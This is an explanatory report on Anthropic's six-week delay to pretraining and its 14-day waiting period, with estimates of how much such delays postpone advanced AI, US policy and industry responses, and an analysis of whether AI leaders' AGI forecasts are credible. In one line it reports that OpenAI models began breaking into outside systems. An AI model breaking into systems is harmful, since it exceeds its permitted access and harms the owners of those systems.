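On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. If progress by January was unsatisfactory, Anthropic would extend the delay.

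The six weeks apply to training a model that doesn't exist yet, though Johnson describes them as a delay in releasing one. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect people trying to use a model for harm. Amodei gave no end date for that pause. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

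Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that its models found many of them.

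Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. During the 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though staff can use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment, so the company can end it. He wants legislators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait may be so much shorter because a company that waits alone falls behind rivals that a law would also delay.

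### How much later will dangerous AI arrive?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put Anthropic's six-week delay into its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

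The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff and existing models keep running experiments, so a model that begins training in January can include six weeks of improvements that a November model would have lacked. What the company loses is the extra help the new model would have given to research in the six weeks by which it is late. A formula much cruder than the project's model shows how this works:

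days lost = length of delay × (1 − 1/*s*)

Here *s* is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster, *s* is 1.06, and a 42-day delay sets research back about 2.4 days. If the new model would double the speed, the same delay sets research back 21 days. Stopping all research for 42 days would set it back the full 42 days.

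If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait, it would postpone AI by more than a single six-week delay, because the wait applies again to every new frontier model. Later models would also speed up research more, so each day without one would set research back further. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

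| Measure | What arrives later | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
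| 60–90 day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait for each new model | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

None of these measures would add close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The figures may also overstate how much time a legal waiting period would add. Lifland assumed that it would start in January 2027, but Congress is unlikely to pass a law within a month. He also assumed that it would cover every small improvement to a model, while Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

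All the estimates come from a model in which AI soon does most AI research, and that assumption matters more than any of the delays in the table. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI is slower to learn which research results will be valuable outside the laboratory. In this variant, AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 rather than June 2027, a difference of 20 months, which is four times the longest delay in the table.

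The estimates also measure only how much later AI arrives, but Anthropic delayed the training run to improve security and alignment. If thieves would have stolen the weights of a model trained in November but can't steal those of one trained in January, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones AGI by only two days. Outsiders can't yet judge whether six weeks is enough time to improve security that much.

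Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay can use up much of one company's lead but barely change when the world gets dangerous AI if its rivals keep working.

Critics who want AI development to stop were unimpressed by the new commitments. In September, Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading the commitments, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 would have been more accurate. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.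 Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

### How rivals answered

Altman and Nadella both praised Hassabis's proposal in July, according to The Information, which noted that praise alone would achieve little. In September, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella endorsed Amodei's call to slow down within hours of his making it, Parekh writes, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed. The endorsements didn't oblige any rival to delay a model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also reports favourable responses from Altman and Musk, but he objects to companies regulating themselves.

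At the end of September, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. The decision concerned fundraising and did not limit training. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted his standards body running "before year-end". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, it doesn't appear to exist. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal. Two weeks later, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) still described it as a plan.

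Stan writes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now reportedly intended to create the authority themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry because US law backs its authority. An AI body without that legal backing could test the models that companies chose to share, but a company that disliked the results could leave.

### How the US government answered

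In June, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of frontier models, which Amodei welcomed as a small step towards the rules he wanted. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework. But Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it didn't publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what a company had agreed to by volunteering.

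Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. But on 29 September he brought technology leaders to the White House to sign an accord on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

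Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The text leaves room for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

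Trump sounded more open to rules in early November than he had in September, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Later that month he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He still wasn't offering the compulsory tests that Amodei and Hassabis want.

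Some members of Congress want far more than either of them. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hasn't become law. Reason magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that in November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

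Amodei also wants to stop AI from building its successors with no human involved, so he and Casar may find some common ground. They will have trouble deciding where a ban should begin, because companies already use AI for much of the ordinary work of AI research. Democrats won the House in November, and Johnson notes that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority. A bill would still have to pass the Senate and then get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

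States have gone further than the federal government. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says he wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas. He also says that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits when its carelessness causes harm.

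### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Antitrust law is partly meant to stop competitors from jointly holding back better products, and paying customers could argue that a slowdown does that. But several executives can say publicly that slower progress would be wise without having agreed to slow down.

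Anthropic's six-week delay carries less of this risk because the company decided on it alone. A slowdown coordinated by Hassabis's standards body, or limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, would require competitors to make the kind of agreement the plaintiffs say is illegal. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

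## Do they know more than outsiders, or have reason to exaggerate?

The leaders of frontier companies see new models months before the public does. They also gain money, staff and political influence when people believe AGI is near. Outsiders therefore have to decide how much weight to give their statements about when it will arrive.

### What insiders can see

Company leaders' clearest advantage over outsiders is access to unreleased models. When Altman talked in October about OpenAI's internal work on Navier–Stokes, he was describing experiments that nobody outside the company could repeat. This advantage grows when a company holds models back for safety. During Anthropic's pause on general releases, for example, its employees can keep learning from models that outsiders can't try.

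Companies also measure how much AI contributes to their own work. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so better hiring can't explain the whole increase.

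None of these figures measures the distance to AGI. A company can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's. If it were worth a tenth as much, six agent-hours would add 60 per cent to what an employee achieves, not 600 per cent. Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention is a bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

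Leaders also know how much computing power the next training run will get, which methods look promising and which have failed. Knowing about the failures is especially useful because companies seldom publish them. But this knowledge helps most with forecasts for the next several months. AGI in three years would depend on models that nobody has designed yet, and insiders have much less advantage in predicting those.

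An episode at OpenAI in 2019 shows how wrong a well-informed insider can be. Amodei was leading a safety team there as the company prepared to train GPT-3, and few people knew more about language models. His team held up talks over a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months because it thought GPT-3 might reach AGI, according to 赵 in *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*. The team was already worried before training began, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. When GPT-3 was finished, it wrote fluently but often failed at arithmetic with long numbers.

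Much inside information eventually becomes public, as the figures on code did. Outsiders who have already used those figures to raise their estimate of the chance that powerful AI will come soon shouldn't raise it again when Amodei cites the same figures as his reason for expecting it. His opinion adds something only if it rests on evidence they haven't seen, or if he interprets the public evidence better than they do.

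### Money and influence

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, gave a simple reason to discount what leaders say. Companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off," he told the AFP news agency (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Kersting also thinks a company can benefit from warning about AI, because people who believe AI is so dangerous that only the company's experts can handle it come to depend on those experts.

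Most academics shared his doubts about the technology at the time. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the AI agents that changed Hassabis's mind in 2026. The question was also about scaling, so someone who answered "unlikely" could still have expected AGI soon by another route.

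In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" to mean overpromising about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check the promises. The paper argues that this sustains investment and attention for longer than ordinary hype would, and that leaders' timelines often shift because of funding cycles, competition and the need to stay ahead in the AI race.

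This theoretical paper interprets a selection of leaders' statements and company documents. It lists forecasts by Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but doesn't test whether the forecasts changed when companies needed money. The leaders' record gives little support to the idea that they did. Legg's estimate has stayed the same through several funding cycles, and Amodei's hardly changed in the run-up to Anthropic's share sale, although a shorter timeline might have helped the sale. Hassabis changed his forecast to later dates during 2025, the year OpenAI raised up to $40 billion.

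Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that leaders benefit from presenting AGI as both near and distant, because a near date attracts investment and a distant one postpones accountability. This could be true, but it is hard to test. If short and long timelines both count as evidence of hype, no forecast could count against the theory. The argument is much stronger against undated statements, which let a speaker keep people's attention without risking being wrong.

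Critics sometimes compare AI executives to tobacco executives talking about the safety of cigarettes. Defenders prefer to compare them to car makers, since anyone who wanted to know how fast cars would be in five years would sensibly ask the people designing them. Both industries knew more than the public, but tobacco companies hid what they knew. Car makers might boast about future models to win subsidies, but buyers would soon find out how fast the cars were. The public can likewise soon check an AI leader's forecast for the next few months by trying the models. But a leader who makes a longer forecast can benefit from it for years before anyone can check it.

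### Karpf's criticism

Karpf, writing in September 2026, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but won't say the same of Altman or Musk. He objects that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote, two months before Anthropic sold its shares.

He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A law requiring all companies to do the testing and auditing Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic little, while its rivals would have to build new teams. The law might still be good, since a careful company will support rules that its careless rivals would find expensive. But Amodei's support for it is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears.

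Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks tolerate resident supervisors because the government requires them, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside will eventually apply to join them. If the evaluators earn the same as those employees, he expects that their pay will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic.

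This matters for timelines because METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is some of the best outside support for Amodei's claims of acceleration. If evaluators lose their independence, the public loses one of its few ways to check what leaders say about unreleased models. Karpf's other points are about who should write the rules, and they don't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Believers choose these jobs

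Even a leader who is sincere and not motivated by money can be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies betting on them. Sceptics stay in universities or start something else, as LeCun did. A frontier company would therefore be full of people who expect AGI soon, even if insiders had no better evidence than outsiders.

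Anthropic is an extreme case because its founders left OpenAI mainly over AI safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei worries new recruits don't share its mission. People who join for the money are less likely to have believed in that mission beforehand, but they have a larger financial reason to want others to believe in it.

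Employees also learn from their chief executive. Amodei addresses them in essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who agrees with Amodei about powerful AI may therefore be repeating what he has told employees.

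*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey Anthropic published in October, shows how much the company's staff differ from the public. Both groups answered mostly the same questions. The sample sizes and some of the results below come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Question, August 2026 | Anthropic staff (1,334) | US adults (10,980) |
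|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own working hours AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% of those with jobs |
| AI could do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

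The last row comes from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The staff figure is well above Nadella's 10 per cent benchmark. The researchers attribute the disagreement between the two groups to different experiences of what AI can do. They don't think the groups hold different theories of how jobs work, because in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

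That would support listening to insiders, but the survey can't separate the effect of working at Anthropic from the effect of who joins. Anthropic could test this by asking new recruits the same questions before their first day and again a year later. If 90 per cent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 before they had seen anything confidential, differences in who joins would explain nearly all of the gap. If the figure rose from 40 to 90 per cent during the year, something inside the company must have changed their minds, although that might be the Vision Quests rather than confidential evidence.

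### How much should a statement change an estimate?

Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within three years, then hears a company leader say it will come soon. The outsider thinks the leader would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it weren't, because of incentives and natural optimism. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

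likelihood ratio = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

Imagine 1,000 such situations. AGI arrives within three years in 200 of them, and the leader says "soon" in 180 of those. It doesn't arrive in the other 800, but the leader still says "soon" in 480. The outsider therefore hears "soon" 660 times, and it is true in 180 of them, or about 27 per cent. The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

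new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is again about 27 per cent.

| What the outsider learns | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A leader who would say "soon" either way says it | 1 | 20% |
| One leader says "soon" | 1.5 | 27% |
| Five leaders with one shared source of information say "soon" | 1.5 | 27% |
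| Leaders with two independent sources say "soon" | 2.25 | 36% |
| Five independent leaders say "soon" | 7.6 | 65% |
| One leader declines to say "soon" | 0.25 | 6% |

The first row shows that the incentive argument can, at most, justify ignoring a leader's prediction. If a leader would predict AGI soon whatever the evidence, the prediction isn't evidence either way, and the outsider should stay at 20 per cent. To argue for a lower figure, a critic needs evidence about the technology.

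This leader has every reason to sound optimistic and would say "soon" in most situations, so declining to say it is much stronger evidence than saying it. As the last row shows, the chance of declining is 0.1 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it isn't, a ratio of a quarter.

How much five leaders' statements should raise the estimate depends more on whether the statements are independent than on how honest each leader is. If they are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and together they raise the estimate from 20 to 65 per cent. If the leaders all rely on the same evidence, their five statements count as one, and the estimate rises only to about 27 per cent.

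The leaders are far from independent, since most of them once worked together at OpenAI or DeepMind. They follow the same scaling trends, hire from the same small pool of researchers and read each other's essays. But each company has its own unreleased models and experiments. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all privately saw their research speeding up, that would be better evidence than one company's results. The 36 per cent in the two-source row is probably closer to the truth than the figure in the five-source row.

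The numbers 0.9 and 0.6 are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Sceptics and defenders mostly disagree about the second, the chance that a leader would say "soon" when it isn't true. Someone who thinks incentives are very strong might set it at 0.85, which would raise the 20 per cent only to about 21. Someone who thinks leaders are careful might use 0.3, which would raise the 20 per cent to about 43.

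### Do warnings help a company?

Leaders often say in the same speech that AGI is near and that it could be catastrophic. Saying it is near can attract investors and recruits, but warning of catastrophe can frighten customers and bring regulation.

Anthropic's warnings have had drawbacks for the company. At a closed meeting with investors and advisers in 2026, a director suggested a campaign to promote AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery, 凤凰网 reported. Amodei refused because he thought the issue was more existential than those earlier companies had faced. The chief executives of Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Palantir have all criticised him, directly or indirectly, some for being too pessimistic. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also listed Amodei's reputation among the risks it described to investors, alongside human extinction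 and its dispute with the Pentagon.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic in September and warned that frontier companies were "gambling with our lives", while a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. Some people suspected a publicity stunt before the share sale. The State of AI, a news site, replied that companies spend money suppressing such messages before a sale. It preferred the simpler explanation that if a company hires people who take extinction seriously, some of them will sometimes act on that concern.

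Anthropic's prospectus fits this reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and was written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If talk of extinction were mainly a way to raise money, Anthropic should have said more about it to investors than to the public, but Mowshowitz thinks it played the danger down. The prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this may have been more for legal reasons than out of conviction. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) points out that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong.

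Kersting and Karpf could still be right that warnings increase a company's influence over the rules. A warning may drive away some of Anthropic's customers and still get the company a place in White House discussions. But even a warning that clearly harmed the company would be evidence mainly about danger, rather than about when AGI will arrive. Someone could share Amodei's belief that AGI has a 25 per cent chance of ending very badly and not expect it until 2045.

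### Can conduct show what leaders believe?

A leader's actions may be better evidence than their statements if someone who didn't believe the statements would lose a lot by acting that way. If an action is three times as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, seeing it would raise the outsider's estimated chance that AGI is near from 20 to about 43 per cent. Few of the companies' actions clearly meet that standard.

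Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the $131 billion it had in hand. This is only weak evidence that AGI is near, because a company that expected strong sales of ordinary AI products, and no AGI for decades, might sign the same contracts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the quarter before, and another year of growth at that rate would more than quadruple it. If the company would sign the contracts with probability 0.9 when AGI is near and 0.7 when it isn't, the outsider's estimate rises only to about 24 per cent.

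Anthropic lost part of its lead by delaying training, and the delay must have displeased some investors. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later it delayed a training run by itself. This is fairly good evidence that its leaders worry about the security and alignment of their next model. It is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive within three years, because a model can be dangerous if hackers use it, even if it isn't close to AGI. Anthropic may also have wanted to strengthen its case for a law that would slow its rivals.

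A share sale is even harder to interpret. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported a further $26 billion from a private placement. An owner who was sure that AGI would arrive in three years might prefer to wait for a much higher price. But a company trying to reach AGI first would need the money now for enormous training runs, and a company that thought AI shares were overpriced would also sell now. All three motives are plausible, so the sale is little evidence either way about whether Anthropic's leaders expect AGI soon.

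This limits what Karpf's remark about going public can prove. The sale suggests that Amodei won't give up Anthropic's position to reduce the risk, but not that he privately expects AGI to be far away. Someone who thinks it is near and trusts himself more than his rivals would want the money even more. The founders' other arrangements are just as ambiguous. They control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026). This might reflect a belief that they are about to make historic decisions, or an ordinary founder's wish to stay in charge. They have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would greatly reduce their financial incentive, but they can revoke the promise, according to the prospectus.

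Altman, whom Karpf trusts less than Amodei, did postpone his company's share sale and gave safety as the reason, but there are other plausible explanations. Newspapers were reporting that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings, and investors in AI shares had lost money in that summer's market swings. Stan (2026) observed in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for share sales within the same fortnight. These actions don't show whether the calls for a slowdown were sincere, because a leader who wants everyone to slow down but refuses to go first could act the same way as one who doesn't mean it.

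Even a perfect costly signal proves only that the leader believes what they say. The 2019 delay to Microsoft's investment was expensive and apparently sincere, but the fear behind it was mistaken. Selection makes this problem worse, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to take these jobs. Suppose an act proved that a leader expected AGI within three years, and that people in such jobs hold this belief with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.4 when it isn't. The act's likelihood ratio would then be at most 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, which would raise a 20 per cent estimate of AGI within three years to 33 per cent. To raise it to 43 per cent, leaders would have to be three times as likely to hold the belief when it is true as when it isn't, however much they sacrificed to show it.

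### When a cautious speaker changes his mind

A forecast of AGI soon should count for more from someone who doesn't make it readily, because false alarms from that person are rarer. Suppose a cautious leader would say "two to three years" with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.2 if it weren't. Both probabilities are lower than the optimist's, but the likelihood ratio is 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the estimate rises from 20 to 38 per cent.

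Hassabis is the best candidate for such a speaker. He lengthened his forecast before shortening it in 2026, which a leader who always wanted AGI to sound close would have avoided. Alphabet funds his laboratory from Google's profits, so he has less need than Altman or Amodei to impress new investors, although Google competes with their companies for staff and customers.

Hassabis's shift deserves less weight for two reasons. It only brought him back to about the date he gave in January 2025, so he has been more changeable than consistently cautious. And everyone could see the useful AI agents he gave as a reason. An outsider who had already taken those agents into account should change their forecast only because of whatever Hassabis learned from Google's unreleased models, and he hasn't said what that was.

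### What they say in private

If leaders were exaggerating in public, their private messages might show it, but most of the evidence suggests that they take AGI seriously in private too. Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that in 2017, when the company had no product to advertise, its founders worried that one person might gain control of AGI. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei, while at OpenAI, wrote memos on a computer with no internet connection and handed out printed copies. At Anthropic, he has had economists model how the singularity would affect American output and unemployment.

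People who have left the companies are useful witnesses because they no longer need to please an employer. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its offices to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Former employees were once selected for the same beliefs as their colleagues, and they may still own shares, but calling for a ban on Anthropic's main line of research is unlikely to raise its share price.

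Documents for investors are weaker evidence of sincerity, since investors are the people a company would most want to impress. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a draft leaked in September already contained the fear that AI could end humanity, so Anthropic didn't add the warning at the last moment. The final version matches what Amodei had said about self-improvement at Davos. Mowshowitz reads it as presenting "closing the loop" as the core business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. According to 虎嗅网, Tom Brown, another founder, used recursive self-improvement as a selling point for the shares. Anthropic is therefore selling investors on this process while Amodei, its chief executive, now wants a law to stop its final, unsupervised stage.

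Financial projections once seemed to contradict the public forecasts. In 2025, sceptics noted that OpenAI reportedly expected annual revenue of $100–120 billion in 2029, less than half of Microsoft's revenue at the time and surprisingly little for a company about to build AGI. Defenders suggested that investors wouldn't have believed a higher figure. Sceptics could reply that OpenAI was then misleading its investors while being candid with the public. Revenue might also lag behind capability, because a company that nearly had AGI could use its computing power for research instead of selling it.

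Anthropic reportedly projected revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027, but by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was already running at about twice that rate. The modest projections were therefore a poor guide to the business, whether or not they reflected its leaders' private beliefs. By August 2026 Anthropic was describing a potential market of more than $30 trillion a year, around a quarter of the world's output. A market that large makes sense only if AI can do much of the work people now do, so the company's financial claims now fit Amodei's forecasts.

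## How have their earlier predictions turned out?

Few of the leaders' predictions are both specific and already due. Of those, OpenAI met one on time, Amodei's most famous one came true late, and Musk missed two. Some people predicted slower progress than occurred, so the table also includes LeCun and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The verdicts are as of early December 2026.

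| Speaker | Date said | Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, except on the broadest count at Anthropic |
| Amodei | March 2025 | "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code in a year | March 2026 | Impossible to judge |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Mid-2027 at the latest | Not yet due |
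| Amodei | 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Altman | October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman | October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI doing most, maybe all, of a software engineer's work in 6–12 months | January 2027 | Not yet due |
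| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level research in several fields within two years | January 2028 | Not yet due; arguably met in mathematics |
| Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | January 2026 | The same by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
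| LeCun | January 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model that objects move with the table they stand on | None | Missed |
| Greenblatt | Autumn 2025 | AI completing 16-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026 | December 2026 | Met at least six months early, so too cautious |

### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, when an interviewer asked how AI would affect jobs, Amodei used programming as his example. He expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, and said it may be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure. Fortune (2025) reported the first prediction as 90 per cent of "all the code produced", and a picture caption dropped his "may" and stated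 that AI would write all code within a year.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The answer changes the figure enormously, and so does the method of counting.

| Whose code | Date | Share by AI | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | October 2025 | About 50% | Lines merged into shared code |
| Anthropic's | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into shared code |
| Google's | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
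| Google's | April 2026 | 75% | New code |
| 266 companies' | Late 2025 | 22% | Developers' own estimates |
| Over 400 companies' | Spring 2026 | 51.9% | Developers' own estimates |
| Widely used open-source packages' | August 2025 | 0.48% | Changes with an explicit AI label |
| Widely used open-source packages' | July 2026 | 5.32% | Changes with an explicit AI label |

Anthropic's own code is the most favourable case for Amodei's 90 per cent claim. About seven months after he made it, Greenblatt checked it in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded that AI wrote around 90 per cent of merged lines on a minority of teams, but about half across the company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90 per cent if one-off scripts are included.

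Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". Early in 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had come true at Anthropic. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged lines at just over 80 per cent in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. According to a footnote, the company's leaders reach 90 per cent or more by including scripts and experimental code, and the 80 per cent figure is conservative because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's work and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Measured by merged lines, the prediction came roughly true at Anthropic, but well after the deadline.

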